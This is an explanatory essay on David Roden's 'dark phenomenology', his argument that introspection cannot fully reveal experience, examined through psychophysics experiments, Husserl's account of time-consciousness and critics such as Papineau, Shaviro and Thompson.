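# David Roden's dark phenomenology and the limits of knowing alien minds

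## What Roden means by dark phenomenology

The British philosopher David Roden holds that parts of human experience are "dark": a person has them, and they may affect what she feels and does, but having them gives her little or no understanding of what they are. He therefore rejects the view, held by some philosophers, that a person can learn what any mind must be like by reflecting on her own. If he is right, reflection is an incomplete guide even to a person's own mind, and a weak basis for claims about minds in general.

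Roden took his doctorate at Cardiff University in 1999 and, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, taught at the Open University for most of the two decades from 2002. He first set out the argument in a paper for a 2011 conference in Bristol on whether phenomenology, the philosophical study of experience, can fit into a scientific picture of the world. The paper appeared as *Nature's Dark Domain* (2013). He then used the argument in *Posthuman Life* (2014), a book about what the technological successors of human beings might be like.

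### What phenomenologists do

Phenomenology, founded by Edmund Husserl (1859–1938), studies experience as a person lives it. A phenomenologist looking at a desk asks how it appears to her, rather than what it weighs or how light from it reaches her eye. She sees one side at a time, yet the desk appears to her as a thing with other sides that she could walk around and see. Her aim is to find structures that belong to seeing in general, rather than to record her own impressions.

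Husserl built phenomenology on a doctrine of evidence. Dan Zahavi, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Edmund Husserl* (2025), explains it with a passport in a desk drawer. I can think that the passport is there, or I can open the drawer and see it. Both acts concern the same passport, but only seeing it presents the passport itself to me and so gives me a direct kind of reason for my belief. Husserl called this direct presence intuition. He held that we may accept whatever intuition presents, just as it presents itself, but only within the limits in which it does so.

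He also thought that the philosopher needs to suspend the assumption, made in daily life and in science, that the world is real. Husserl called this "bracketing", or *epoché* in Greek. The phenomenologist stops relying on physics and on the desk's existence so that she can ask how anything comes to appear as real. She does not reject physics or doubt that the desk exists. Husserl described this inquiry as "prior to all natural knowledge and science".

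Bracketing seems to make phenomenology independent of science. A neuroscientist's scanners, readings and colleagues' reports must all appear to somebody before they can serve as evidence, so an account of appearing that borrowed its conclusions from neuroscience would assume what it set out to explain. As Roden describes this view, which he opposes, a phenomenologist can advise a cognitive scientist on what it means to call the brain a thing, but the cognitive scientist has no advice to give in return.

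The idea that intuition gives us some access to things independently of theory is also attractive because it would stop a regress. The American philosopher W. V. Quine argued that any theory has rival interpretations. To say what a theory is about, we need another theory, which also has rival interpretations, and so on without end.

From this position phenomenologists make *transcendental claims*, which are claims about what must hold for there to be any experience, object or agent at all. They present these claims as known independently of science. For example, Husserl's theory of time holds that no one could experience a lasting object without a certain continuous awareness of time. This is meant to be true of every possible subject. If it is true, and if we can know it by reflection, then we already know something about the mind of any alien or machine that experiences objects.

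### Intuition and closure

Roden assumes less about intuition than Husserl does. Philosophers as different as Wilfrid Sellars and Jacques Derrida have denied that anything is ever simply "given" to us, and Roden does not want his case to depend on that dispute. He therefore uses "intuition" as a placeholder for whatever capacity, real or imagined, lets a person grasp the nature of an experience by having it and reflecting on it. He leaves the details to phenomenologists and asks only how far the capacity extends.

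*Closure* is the assumption that only better intuition can correct a description of experience. Suppose a researcher builds a neural-network model of how the brain generates our sense of passing time. If closure holds, the researcher might use the model to explain why we have that sense, but could never use it to show that a phenomenologist had misdescribed what the sense is like.

Closure does not make phenomenologists infallible. One can persuade another to look again, and the second look may overturn the first. Husserl accepted that what seems evident may turn out false, and Zahavi quotes him as adding that only similar evidence could "shatter" it. This is close to closure but not the same, because Husserl's "evidence" includes seeing the passport as well as reflecting on the seeing. He is still open to Roden's argument because his bracketing keeps scientific findings out of the description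 from the start.

### Dark features of experience

The 2013 paper calls a feature of conscious experience dark when the person who has it gains from it "no explicit or implicit understanding of its nature". Few people could say offhand what it is to see a desk as solid, but with a little prompting most will agree that they took it to have a back. They understood this implicitly all along, and reflection made it explicit. A person can't come to understand a dark feature this way, however patient or well trained they are, because they have no implicit understanding of it to reflect on.

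Roden gave examples in a 2016 blog post, which the website post *Posthuman* (2016) quotes. A listener may notice and report a tiny difference in pitch but be unable to remember it. Someone may have felt a euphoria she can never recover, or a terror she cannot put into words.

His wording has softened over the years. In the blog post, he allows that a dark phenomenon may offer a yardstick for its own description, but not a sufficient one. *Disconnection at the Limit* (Roden, 2018) describes contents or structures of experience that do not give us "much or any" understanding of them. This makes darkness a matter of degree, which is surely easier to defend, because the listener knows at least that she heard a difference in pitch. But a phenomenologist may reply that a little understanding is enough to begin from.

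Researchers can still study a dark feature through its effects, since it can change a person's dispositions, feelings or actions without making her any better at describing it. We would then depend on theory and instruments to learn about it, much as we do for the unobservable parts of the physical universe. Roden expects theories of dark features to be tested like other scientific theories, by whether they work in practice, are simple, and fit with the rest of science.

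A dark experience can still be conscious. The listener hears the difference in pitch and can attend to it while it lasts, but she lacks the kind of access that would tell her much about the nature of what she hears.

In the 2016 post, Roden admitted to hesitating between a "thin" reading, on which darkness is simply a limit on what we can know about an experience by having it, and a "thick" one, on which the dark side of experience is something basic that eludes theory in principle. The 2013 argument depends on the thin reading, because it leaves dark features for science to study, and science could not study features that no theory can reach. The critic Steven Shaviro, in a passage from *Discognition* that a blog reposted in 2017, finds Roden's account of darkness compelling but questions his conclusion that we can examine dark experience only from the outside, by scientific means.

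### The argument against closure

The core of the 2013 paper runs as follows.

1. Closure holds only if intuition can reach the whole of experience. Where it cannot reach, no amount of better intuiting will correct a mistaken description.
2. Some features of experience may be dark, and so beyond the reach of intuition.
3. If those features are bound up with others that we can intuit, then intuition may mislead us about the whole, and not merely leave a part of it out.
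4. Cognitive science and other empirical disciplines may have methods of observation that get round the limits of intuition.
5. Where they do, their findings can correct phenomenologists' descriptions, and closure fails.
6. A discipline that is open to correction in this way cannot claim to know, independently of science, what all experience must be like.

So far this is a conditional argument. It does not show that anything is dark, only what would follow if something were.

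A phenomenologist could resist at the third step by granting that there are dark features and then bracketing them as theoretical posits, as she already does with electrons and neurons. Roden replies that this works only if any dark features are separate from the features we can intuit and do not affect them, an assumption he calls *disjointness*. If disjointness holds, phenomenologists cannot study the dark features but can still describe the rest securely. If it fails, the loss is much worse, because they cannot tell by intuition alone which of their descriptions the dark features have distorted.

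Roden's example is a range of colours or pitches that we can grasp in broad steps but not in its finest ones. A person notices that the broad shades are ordered and infers that the finest shades must be too. This may be the fallacy of division, which assumes that what is true of a whole is true of its parts (a heavy machine may consist entirely of light components). Her conclusion might still be true, but if it is false, she cannot discover this through intuition, and closure rules out relying on anyone else's word.

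Roden uses the history of genetics to explain what would become of the discipline. In the nineteenth century, Gregor Mendel bred pea plants and found that traits pass from parents to offspring in regular patterns, but he knew nothing of DNA. Some philosophers therefore take classical genetics to be a refined account of how to breed for certain traits, not a description of the mechanism of heredity. Once molecular biology supplied a mechanism, one could ask what Mendel's theory had really been about. One answer is that molecular genetics has reduced or replaced it. Another is that the two have such different aims that neither could replace the other.

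Roden suggests that phenomenologists may be in Mendel's position. Their descriptions can be accurate and useful without revealing the nature of what they describe. In his words, "phenomenology cannot tell us what phenomenology is really 'about'". He recommends keeping the discipline as a *naturalised phenomenology*, which treats the description of experience as one fallible empirical method among others, open to correction by science and able to inform science in return.

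The comparison is helpful but leaves out the most contentious point. Unlike Mendel, who never claimed that his ratios set conditions every later science must respect, Husserl claimed something of the kind for his own results, and his defenders still do. *Human Experience and Nature* (Carel and Meacham 2013), the introduction to the volume that contains Roden's paper, summarises a contribution by the philosopher Dermot Moran that takes the opposite side from Roden. Moran holds that the way the world appears to us is something that subjects achieve together and that every science presupposes, rather than one more objective fact within the world. If Moran is right, a neuroscientist who offers to correct a phenomenologist's description is talking about something else, and Roden's fourth step assumes what he needs to prove.

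Carel and Meacham describe Roden's target as the claim to provide the "exhaustive" conditions of possible experience. A phenomenologist could make a more modest defence by giving up exhaustiveness, admitting that fine shades of colour are dark, and still claiming to know a few conditions that any experience must meet. Dark colours would not trouble her much unless they were connected to those conditions. Roden therefore needs to show that a structure on which transcendental claims rest is dark, preferably with an argument that starts from the phenomenologists' own standards. He looks for both the structure and the argument in the experience of time.

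### Why the argument bears on posthumans

In *Posthuman Life* Roden defends *speculative posthumanism*, the claim that powerful nonhuman agents could arise from a technological process that humans began. He claims only that such agents are possible, not that they would be better than us or that anyone should try to create them. His *disconnection thesis* defines a posthuman as an agent that originated, itself or through its ancestors, in the human technological system and now acts outside it. This system, which he calls the "Wide Human", includes people and the tools, institutions and domestic animals that depend on them. A factory robot that needs people to power and repair it remains part of the system, however clever it is, and for this reason Roden (2013), in *The Disconnection Thesis*, did not count the artificial intelligence of the time as posthuman. A line of robots that found its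 own energy, built its own successors and pursued purposes no human had set would count as posthuman. A discarded phone would not, because it is not an agent, even though it has dropped out of human use.

The thesis leaves open what posthuman minds would be like. Some philosophers would argue on transcendental grounds that a posthuman must experience time and objects in something like the way we do to be an agent at all. Roden calls views that set such conditions in advance "bounded", and his own "unbounded". Kasper Raus explains in a review of *Posthuman Life* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that Roden uses dark phenomenology to argue that the study of human experience cannot supply these conditions.

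To support these claims, Roden cites experiments on hearing and seeing, which suggest that people can tell apart many more pitches and colours than they can later recognise. He also argues that Husserl's theory of time requires more structure than any finite person could intuit. He extends his claims to other minds by inference, which he supports with a thought experiment about an agent that can remake any detail of its own structure.

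## Experiments on hearing and seeing

Roden links understanding an experience to being able to recognise it. Phenomenologists rely on intuition to judge whether a description of experience is right. But someone who can't recognise a shade of blue when she sees it again can't judge whether a description fits it. Roden concludes that any feature of experience too fine for us to recognise is dark. He draws his evidence for such features from psychophysics, the branch of psychology that measures how sensations vary with physical stimuli.

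### Telling apart and recognising

In the experiments Roden has in mind, people can detect very fine differences between two tones or two patches of colour presented together. When the same stimuli come one after the other, people can no longer sort them reliably.

On average, listeners can tell apart over a thousand steps of frequency across the range of hearing. Even trained musicians can identify far fewer musical intervals, which are distances between notes, such as a "fourth" or a "tritone". They often overlook a mistuning about as large as the smallest pitch difference people can ordinarily hear. Roden says that people can discriminate about ten million differences in colour but have about thirty colour words.

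Both colour figures, which Roden takes from the philosopher Pete Mandik, should be treated with caution. Mandik's *Color-consciousness conceptualism* (2011) also gives ten million for the shades, but more recent estimates are lower. In *Swiping colors in virtual reality*, Aizenman, Goll and colleagues (2026) put the number between one thousand and two million, depending on the experimental conditions. *The well-tempered color circle* (2024) uses a strict test that counts two hues as distinct only if people can tell them apart 95 per cent of the time. The typical participant had 58 distinct hues around the colour circle, which suggests roughly a thousand colours once lightness and saturation vary too.

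Counting colour words also underestimates what people can recognise. Mandik points out that the usual count of eleven basic English colour terms omits "azure" because it is rare and "light blue" because it is two words. A speaker who lacks the word "vermilion" can still think of a shade as more red than orange, and can combine such concepts without any obvious limit.

People can also remember a pitch without having a name for it. *Absolute pitch in involuntary musical imagery* (2024) compared 132 songs that were stuck in people's heads with the original recordings. On average the imagined song was little more than a semitone off, whether or not the person had heard it recently, which suggests that the pitch was in long-term memory. A semitone is still coarse compared with the differences people can hear. The range of hearing covers about 120 semitones, so if people can discriminate a thousand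 steps across that range, each semitone would contain about eight of them.

A fairer test is to have people match colours across a delay, without using words. Papineau (2015), in *Can We Really See a Million Colours?*, cites a 1955 experiment in which most observers could reliably judge whether colours seen at separate times were the same or different for only a few dozen colours. People can therefore still discriminate more colours than they can recognise, but the difference may be a factor of thirty rather than the three hundred thousand that Roden's figures imply.

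Even broad colour categories are less stable than Roden's picture suggests. Aizenman and colleagues had twenty people play a virtual-reality game in which they hit each approaching cube with whichever of two coloured sabers better matched its stripe. When the researchers shifted the range of hues towards green or blue, the players' border between the two colours moved part of the way in the same direction. The players matched colours quickly and with both sabers in view, so the result may not apply to careful naming. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a person has a fixed standard for "blue" against which to check descriptions of her experience.

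The British philosopher David Papineau raises a more serious difficulty. Roden assumes that each discriminable shade produces its own experience, which memory then fails to keep. Papineau thinks most of these experiences never occur. On his view, a single surface produces one of perhaps a hundred colour responses, and a separate response registers how two neighbouring surfaces differ. A viewer might see two samples as orange, and the left one as redder, without a distinct experience of either exact shade. Seeing the 23rd shade of orange beside the 24th could then feel the same as seeing the 27th beside the 28th.

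If Papineau is right, the fine shades are not dark experiences, because a person looking at one surface doesn't experience colour that finely. But this would not rescue closure, the assumption that only better intuition can correct a description of experience. Papineau says that the number of colour responses depends on how the brain is organised and that introspection can't easily reveal that number. He and his opponents disagree about what it is like to look at an orange surface, and neither side can settle this by looking more carefully.

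### Sperling's letters

The other main experiment Roden cites concerns how much a person sees in a glance. People who glimpse a group of letters often insist that they saw more than they can report. Sperling (1960), in *The Information Available in Brief Visual Presentations*, found a way to test this. He showed five people cards for 50 milliseconds each. Each card had twelve letters and numbers in three rows of four. When he asked them to report everything on a card, they got an average of 4.3 characters right.

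Sperling then asked for only one row. Just after the card disappeared, he played a high, middle or low tone to indicate which row the viewer should write down. She could not know the row in advance, so her score on it was a fair sample of what she had available from the whole card. Sperling multiplied the score by three and got an average of 9.1 characters out of twelve. When he delayed the tone by one second, the estimate fell to between four and five, close to what people managed when they tried to report the whole card.

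Roden mentions only the first half of this, the contrast between seeing nearly everything and naming about four characters. Without the tone, we would have only the viewers' word that they had taken in more than they could name. The tone shows that their visual systems briefly held information about most of the characters, but we still don't know whether they consciously saw them all.

The American philosopher Ned Block thinks the viewers experienced all or nearly all the characters but could move only about four into working memory, the short-term store we use for thinking and reporting. He distinguishes what an experience is like from whether its content is available for reasoning and speech, and concludes that experience "overflows" what we can report.

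Daniel Dennett, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), denied that there could be any facts about a person's consciousness beyond what she can know of it. On this view, the extra characters were information in the visual areas of the brain that never reached working memory, and so never became fully conscious. *How Does Peripheral Vision Feel Rich?* (2026) explains that, for Dennett, people still feel they saw everything because they confuse information they could get by looking again with information they already have.

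Dennett's view would be a problem for Roden because it leaves no room for dark experience. Roden notes that it would also give phenomenologists the assurance they want, because if nothing in a person's experience can escape her knowledge, intuition can reach all of it. Although Dennett was unsympathetic to phenomenology, his theory would on this point help to secure its independence from science.

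Robert Van Gulick offers a third reading, in which access comes in degrees. Sperling's viewers knew that they had seen an array of twelve characters but could not say which ones. They may therefore have been conscious of the whole array, with only poor access to it.

Roden's position is close to Van Gulick's. He adds that people often miss large changes in a scene, which suggests that they think their experience is more detailed than it is. A dark experience may thus be vaguer than the person believes, rather than richer than she can describe. So Roden's case doesn't depend on Block's. If the viewers' experience was blurred and they believed it was sharp, they were wrong about their own experience, and it took an experiment to show this.

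Recent work supports Van Gulick's reading more than Block's. Comay, Solovey and Barttfeld (2025), in *Iconic versus working memory metacognition to evaluate the richness of perception*, showed 101 people a ring of letters for a quarter of a second. Either a quarter of a second or eight seconds later, they asked where a particular letter had been and how confident the person was. They adjusted the number of letters so that everyone answered correctly about half the time. People reached this score with more letters after the short delay, as Sperling's work suggests, but their confidence was a poorer guide to whether they were right.

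Comay and colleagues take this as evidence against rich experience, since people seem to have less conscious access to the extra information. They admit that the longer delay also gave people more time to reflect on what they had seen, which might explain the difference. Even after the short delay, people's confidence ratings were better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. For Roden, the result is ambiguous, because someone would be poor at judging how well she had seen the letters whether she had a dark experience of them or took them in unconsciously.

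Kim and Chong (2026), in *Reappraising intuitions about consciousness*, review studies that let people report partial awareness of an item, instead of only whether they saw it. People who viewed arrays like Sperling's then described partial and generic experiences of the characters, which is roughly what Van Gulick would expect. However, Kim and Chong consider only forms of consciousness that affect what people can do, and say their approach can't directly test claims about experience that has no such effects.

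The dispute was still open in August 2026, when *A Control-Theoretic Formulation of Global Workspace Theory* called it one of the central disputes in the science of consciousness. The paper describes a brain state that receives information without making it widely available, but notes that we would need an independent theory or measurement to know that such a state is an experience.

### Raffman qualia

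Philosophers have drawn opposite conclusions from the gap between discrimination and recognition. In 1995, Diana Raffman used it to defend *qualia*, the felt qualities of experience, as irreducibly subjective. Her opponents were physicalists, who hold that facts about the mind are physical facts and so need to explain why no description of the brain seems to capture what it is like to see red. One answer is that we pick out our experiences with special concepts that work by recognition alone. Such a concept labels an experience without describing it, so nobody could work out the label from a physical description. On this account, the mystery comes from our concepts, not from an extra fact about experience.

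Raffman replied that recognitional concepts are too coarse. Suppose someone sees a very specific shade, red-31, but can't remember it well enough to recognise it later. She is aware of how the shade looks but has no recognitional concept of it, so the physicalist can't use such a concept to explain why her experience seems subjective.

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger accepted Raffman's evidence and used it to argue against qualia. Philosophers traditionally think of a quale as a simple, subjective property that a person can identify by introspection. But identifying a property requires recognizing it when it appears again, and people can't do that with the finest shades. Metzinger named these finest differences *Raffman qualia*. He concluded that philosophers had posited the traditional quale, since the simplest things we perceive don't fit its definition.

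Metzinger thinks science can still study Raffman qualia. He wrote that "Neurophenomenology is possible; phenomenology is impossible". In his view, people can attend to these qualia while they last, and researchers can identify them by the stimuli that cause them and by their effects on behaviour.

A defender of qualia could object that being aware of red-31 for a moment is enough to know what it is like, and that forgetting it a second later doesn't undo the knowledge. Metzinger answers that such knowledge can't outlast the "specious present", the brief stretch of time that we experience as now. This makes the knowledge nearly useless to a phenomenologist, who has to compare experiences and describe them to other people, though it doesn't show that the knowledge is unreal.

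Roden can therefore argue against closure whether Raffman or Metzinger is right about the finest shades. He sides with Metzinger because he wants science to be able to study what intuition misses. He thinks any conscious state, even a dark one, is conscious because other parts of the mind and brain have access to it. If Raffman were right that the finest shades are irreducibly subjective, neither introspection nor neuroscience could give a full account of them.

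### Noë's formulas and Xenakis's charcoal

Some philosophers hold that our concepts are as fine-grained as our perceptions. On a simple version of this view, a person can always think of a colour as "that shade" while she is looking at it. Mandik illustrates the standard objection with an example from a paint shop. A customer holds up a chip and says she wants her flat painted this colour, then drops it into a pile of very similar chips and can't find it again. If having a concept means being able to apply it on more than one occasion, she never had a concept of that shade.

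Alva Noë makes a more elaborate proposal in *Action in Perception* (2004). He argues that to perceive something is to have a practical grasp of how its appearance would change if we moved. We see a tomato as solid because we implicitly expect that moving our heads would bring more of it into view. Noë thinks colours are also present in experience as possibilities of this kind. A person can use the shade she now sees to refer to others by a formula, such as "all blues lighter than the blue I currently see". If he is right, she implicitly understands even shades too fine to remember, and reflection might make that understanding explicit.

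Roden's first reply is that the formula assumes the finest shades are ordered in the same way as the broad ones, and a person can't check this by intuition. Inferring this from the order of the broad shades would risk the fallacy of division.

This shows only that the formula might fail. It seems to work fairly well for hue, since Aizenman and colleagues could choose a series of blues and greens spaced one and a half just-noticeable differences apart. But they based that spacing on measurements of which shades people can tell apart. If the fine shades do form an order, we know this from experiments, as Roden would expect.

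His second reply is that many things we perceive don't lie on a simple scale. Musicians distinguish a piano from a violin playing the same note by timbre, which depends partly on how loudness changes over time. Struck wood or metal gets loud quickly and then fades in a regular way. Other sounds, both natural and synthetic, rise and fall in patterns so complex that no formula like "lighter than this one" would identify the sounds closest to them. A listener may expect the next sound to be of the same general type without anticipating it in detail.

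Roden's example is *Concret PH*, which Iannis Xenakis composed for a pavilion at the 1958 world's fair in Brussels. The Spatial Sound Institute's *Concrete PH (1958/2016)* explains that Xenakis made the piece entirely from the sound of burning charcoal, which he cut into one-second fragments, transposed and layered many times. The result is a dense crackle about two and a half minutes long.

Roden compares an eight-second passage with a loop that repeats its first second eight times. He suspects that most listeners could tell them apart, because the loop's pitch and loudness obviously repeat. They would know that the original has structure the loop lacks, but this would not teach them to recognise that structure elsewhere, for instance within the whole piece.

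Listeners who hear the difference also wouldn't know what kind of thing they had been aware of. Their experience of the original may have contained a constantly updated record of each crackle, or only tendencies, a sense of how the sound was developing, as Noë might say. Roden adds that the answer doesn't affect closure, since a tendency can be as hard to intuit as a sound that is actually present.

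The example is persuasive, though Roden reports no test of it. A listener might detect the loop simply by noticing the repetition, and infer that the original must contain something more. Some of what is dark to a beginner may also not be dark to an expert. Papineau suggests that painters and interior decorators may have many more colour responses than other people, and someone who heard the passage a hundred times might come to know parts of it. But to answer Roden fully, a phenomenologist would have to show that training could remove the limit altogether, and no experiment on pitch or colour suggests that it could.

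### Whether science can do better

In the 2013 paper, Roden leaves the study of dark experience to cognitive scientists, neuroscientists and people who build computer models of the mind. Shaviro objects in *Discognition* (2016) that the important division is between what we can grasp in concepts and what we can't, not between first-person and third-person methods. He argues that introspection and experiment both bring experience under concepts, and that neither can reach dark experience because it can't be grasped that way.

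The objection comes from a broader view of the mind. Angerer (2019), reviewing the book in *Synaptic Chips, Non-Cognizers, and Wild Minds*, explains that Shaviro emphasises sentience, the capacity to sense or feel, rather than intelligence or nonconscious cognition. On his account even a plant or a thermostat can sense, although neither is conscious. Someone who thinks sensing is much more widespread than thinking will not expect thought to capture it.

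Shaviro's objection goes too far as a claim about everything we fail to recognise. Sperling measured how much information people take in at a glance and how quickly they lose it, neither of which they could have discovered by introspection. Psychophysicists have done the same for fine differences in pitch and colour. But these experiments measure information, and more than sixty years after Sperling's, researchers still disagree about whether his viewers experienced the characters they could not name. The objection is strongest here, because each proposed test relies on some report or judgement by the viewer, and the dispute is about what such reports leave out. Roden can answer that science often progresses slowly on questions it eventually settles.

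Roden has not always been so confident. In the 2016 post that *Posthuman* quotes, he recalls an online reading group on *Posthuman Life* whose discussion had centred on his hesitation between the "thin" and "thick" readings of darkness. The thick reading, on which no theory can explain dark experience, would bring him close to Shaviro. It would also bring him back towards Raffman, since a basic element of experience that no theory can capture closely resembles the irreducibly subjective quality he had rejected, following Metzinger.

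## The argument from the experience of time

Husserl's account of how we experience any object rests on his account of how we experience time, whereas little that phenomenologists say about the mind depends on the finest shades of colour. Roden thinks that if the structure of experienced time is dark, this would be "devastating" for phenomenologists' transcendental claims, their claims about what every possible mind must be like.

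For Husserl, experiencing a real thing, such as a desk, means experiencing something that stays the same while its appearances change. This requires some awareness that one view of it follows another. Even the experience of objects outside time depends on this awareness. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenology and Time-Consciousness* points out that counting from one to five takes time, although the numbers themselves are timeless.

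Husserl treated the awareness of time as a condition of experiencing anything. Roden argues that if the structure of this awareness is dark, we have no reason to give it a different status from "rocks or cats", and it becomes one more thing in the world for science to investigate.

### Hearing a melody

Husserl explained the structure of experienced time with the example of a melody. Suppose a listener's hearing consisted of separate instants, and she heard the notes C, D and E, one in each. Nothing in the third instant would connect E with the earlier notes. She would hear the notes one after another without experiencing their succession, so she would never hear a melody.

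Husserl thought memory could not supply the connection. If the listener had to recall C and D while E sounded, she would mostly be remembering the melody and hardly hearing it. Recall also cannot explain her sense of the past, since she must already have that sense to take a recalled note to be past.

Husserl concluded that each moment of experience must include an awareness of more than the present. Tim van Gelder's *Wooden Iron?* (1996) presents this as central to explaining how we hear a melody, since at any moment the listener is aware of more than the note then sounding. When the note D follows C, the listener has a *primal impression* of D, a *retention* of C (an awareness of it as just past), and a *protention* (an anticipation of what comes next). None of the three can occur without the others.

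When E arrives, her impression of D turns into a retention. The retention is happening now, although the note is over. It also carries the earlier retention of C, so she hears the notes in order and not as a chord. Husserl held that this change from impression to retention is continuous. Otherwise there would be gaps between the moments, as in the picket fence.

Husserl was describing the structure of impression, retention and protention, not time as clocks measure it. Two people at a fifty-minute lecture can agree on its length even if one found it slow and the other quick. Husserl thought that both the agreed length and the felt pace depend on this more basic structure, which is the same in both listeners.

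### The argument from representationalism

Roden's first argument starts from representationalism, the view that thoughts and experiences are physical states that carry content. A pattern of brain activity might represent a rising melody, for example. Some philosophers think such a state gets its content from its relation to things outside the head, and others think it gets it from its relation to other brain states. Either way, Roden argues, having content is just another relation physical things can stand in, and brain states change in the same physical time as chemical reactions.

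Representationalism reverses Husserl's order of explanation. Husserl explained what it is to be an object by how objects appear to us over time. A representationalist has to assume that objects and physical processes exist before she can explain how anything appears.

Representationalism also causes a problem of method. A state of the listener's brain represents the melody, so she can describe how its notes follow one another. To describe her *experience* of the melody, she needs a second state that represents the first. The second state may not capture everything in the first that matters to her experience of time. However carefully she reflected, she might miss something that science could find, in which case closure would fail.

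Roden concedes that this is "hardly a conclusive argument". Representationalism may be false, and followers of Husserl already reject it. The point about method could hold without most of representationalism, since it requires only that reflecting on an experience is a separate act from having it. Even then, it would show only that reflection might miss something about time.

### The Argument from Intuitive Overreach

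Roden's second argument uses only what Husserl himself accepted. He calls it the "Argument from Intuitive Overreach", and it runs roughly as follows.

1. Phenomenologists may accept a description of experience only so far as intuition supports it.
2. To explain how we hear a melody as one lasting thing, Husserl says that every moment of experience combines impression, retention and protention, and passes continuously into retention.
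3. If the process is continuous, it has no gaps. Every stretch of experience, however short, then divides into shorter stretches with the same threefold structure, and so on without end.
4. No finite person could inspect this structure at every scale.
5. Intuition therefore can't confirm that experience has the structure Husserl describes.
6. By the standard in the first step, his theory goes beyond its evidence. We should judge it as we judge other theories, and science can then correct it.

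The philosopher David Wood had already argued in 1989 that Husserl posited this endlessly nested structure because his theory of knowledge needed it, not because he had found it in experience. Roden turns this into a dilemma. Experienced time must be continuous to make objects possible in the way Husserl thinks, but if it is continuous, intuition can't grasp it fully.

Roden adds that if there is always a finer scale of time to examine, getting to know the structure of one's own experience is as endless a task as seeing a physical thing from every side, a comparison Husserl would have found unwelcome.

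A one-second tone illustrates the fourth step, though Roden does not use this example. Repeated halving divides the tone into pieces of 500 milliseconds, then 250, and after six halvings about 16. On Husserl's theory, a listener hearing a piece of any of these lengths retains the one before it as just past. To confirm this by listening, she would at least have to tell which of two neighbouring pieces came first.

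Experiments suggest that she could not. *The role of tone duration in dichotic temporal order judgment II* (Fostick and Babkoff, 2022) gives 17 milliseconds as the classic estimate of the gap people need between the starts of two sounds to report their order correctly three-quarters of the time. Most later studies found that people need longer. Fostick and Babkoff played 226 young adults two identical tones, one to each ear, and found that they needed about 66.5 milliseconds. People aged 60 to 75 needed about 100. The listener would lose track of the order at the sixth halving by the classic estimate, and at the fourth by the newer one.

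She might still notice that there were two sounds. According to *Perceiving temporal structure within and between the senses*, people can detect gaps of only two or three milliseconds in clicks and noise, and of about 6 to 17 milliseconds in pure tones. They may even tell a low–high pair of tones from a high–low pair without hearing which tone came first. *Short-term cognitive fatigue effect on auditory temporal order judgments* (Simon, Takács and colleagues, 2020) suggests that at short intervals the two pairs differ in overall pitch, because the later tone contributes more to it. As with Xenakis's charcoal and its loop, the listener can tell two sounds apart without knowing how either is built up.

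These thresholds show only that people can't check Husserl's description at very short scales just by listening. They don't show that retention stops at 17 or 66 milliseconds, because they measure clock time, which Husserl sets aside, and they concern two separate sounds, while a steady tone has none to put in order.

### Allowing gaps, or keeping to what we can report

A phenomenologist could give up continuity and allow that experience has gaps. Roden answers that this would still commit her to dark features. The melody seems unbroken to the listener, so any gaps would be facts about her experience that she could not discover through reflection. The phenomenologist might reply that a gap is an absence of experience rather than a dark experience, much as Papineau thinks that we never experience the finest shades of colour at all. But closure would still fail if there were gaps, because she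 would be wrong to describe her experience as continuous and reflection alone could not show her the mistake.

Roden does not consider the possibility that experience comes in short, overlapping stretches. Each stretch could contain an impression, a retention and a protention without containing shorter stretches of the same kind. There would then be neither gaps nor endless nesting, so the third step of Roden's argument is weaker than he suggests. However, a phenomenologist who held this view would still need to know how long the stretches last and whether they overlap. If they are as short as the intervals in the experiments on order, she is unlikely to find out by reflection.

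She could instead say that experienced time has no more structure than people can notice and report. Dennett held the same view about consciousness in general. Roden thinks scientists could easily accept this view of time, since it would limit their evidence about experienced time to people's reports. He also thinks it would leave too little structure to support an account of how objects are possible.

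He asserts this second point more than he argues for it. A listener can report hearing E as following D, and a phenomenologist might claim that any mind capable of hearing a melody must do at least that. But she could not use Husserl's explanation of how anyone does it, which relied on a continuous process beneath what people report. She would also need to explain how human listeners' reports could show what every possible mind must do.

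### Can we grasp continuity as a rule?

Roden considers a reply modelled on Noë's formulas for fine shades of colour. Perhaps we intuit the continuity of experienced time by grasping a rule by which the present turns into the just past. It may be a mistake to picture experienced time as an infinite collection of parts that someone would have to inspect one by one. Husserl himself did not think it was made up of independent pieces, and called it a "single continuum that is constantly modified".

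Roden asks at what scales the rule applies. If it applies at every scale, the threefold structure repeats without end, and no finite person could finish investigating it.

This answer is insufficient on its own, because people often grasp rules with infinitely many instances. A child who understands that she can always add one to a number knows, without counting them all, that the numbers never run out. If a finite person can understand the number series, it is not obvious why she could not understand a continuum.

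But we can understand a rule without knowing whether something follows it. The rule for adding one defines the whole numbers, so there is no further question of whether they obey it. With experience, that question remains. Someone can understand the statement that every quantity of water divides into smaller quantities of water, and find it true at every scale she can see, even though it is false at the scale of molecules. Similarly, she might understand what it would be for her experience to be continuous at every scale and still not know whether it is. Roden's answer therefore succeeds as an objection to our *knowing* that experienced time is continuous, but not to our understanding the idea.

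Husserl could still argue that experience *must* be continuous, because otherwise we could not hear melodies, and we plainly do. But this would be an inference to the best explanation, not a report of what intuition presents, and it would be only as strong as the case against other explanations. Some philosophers think that hearing three notes is a single experience that lasts as long as the notes do, so each instant doesn't have to contain the past. Roden mentions the widely held idea that the brain keeps track of time through recurrent networks, which feed earlier input back to modify their response to what comes next. We would need evidence from psychology and neuroscience to choose between such accounts, and closure was supposed to rule out that need.

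Roden calls experienced time "crepuscular", with both light and dark aspects. The listener does hear one note follow another, and Husserl's theory may be a useful approximation of this experience.

### Thompson's objection

The philosopher Evan Thompson, who has long worked to connect phenomenology and cognitive science, accepted much of this but rejected the conclusion. In *Phenomenology and Naturalism* (Thompson 2014), a review of the volume that contains Roden's paper, he calls the discussion of dark phenomena "illuminating". He agrees that phenomenologists can't work in complete independence and need to learn from experiments. But he denies that phenomenology can then only "provide data about what is available to introspection". He says other papers in the volume show that it can also supply new concepts and models for understanding nature.

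One of his examples is a paper by the philosopher Matthew Ratcliffe about our sense of reality. Ratcliffe argues that to take something to be the case, a person must already have a sense of what else is possible, for instance that the thing might be absent or imaginary. This sense can change in illnesses such as schizophrenia, and Thompson thinks the discipline is important for describing how. A psychiatrist who used such a description would get both a patient's report and a new way to think about the illness.

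In *Evan Thompson on Dark Phenomena* (2014), Roden replied that he had never denied this. If experience is not completely dark, he expects reflection on it to produce useful concepts and reveal something about nature. He denies only that reflection alone can give "future proof" grounds for claims about which features of experience could never be otherwise.

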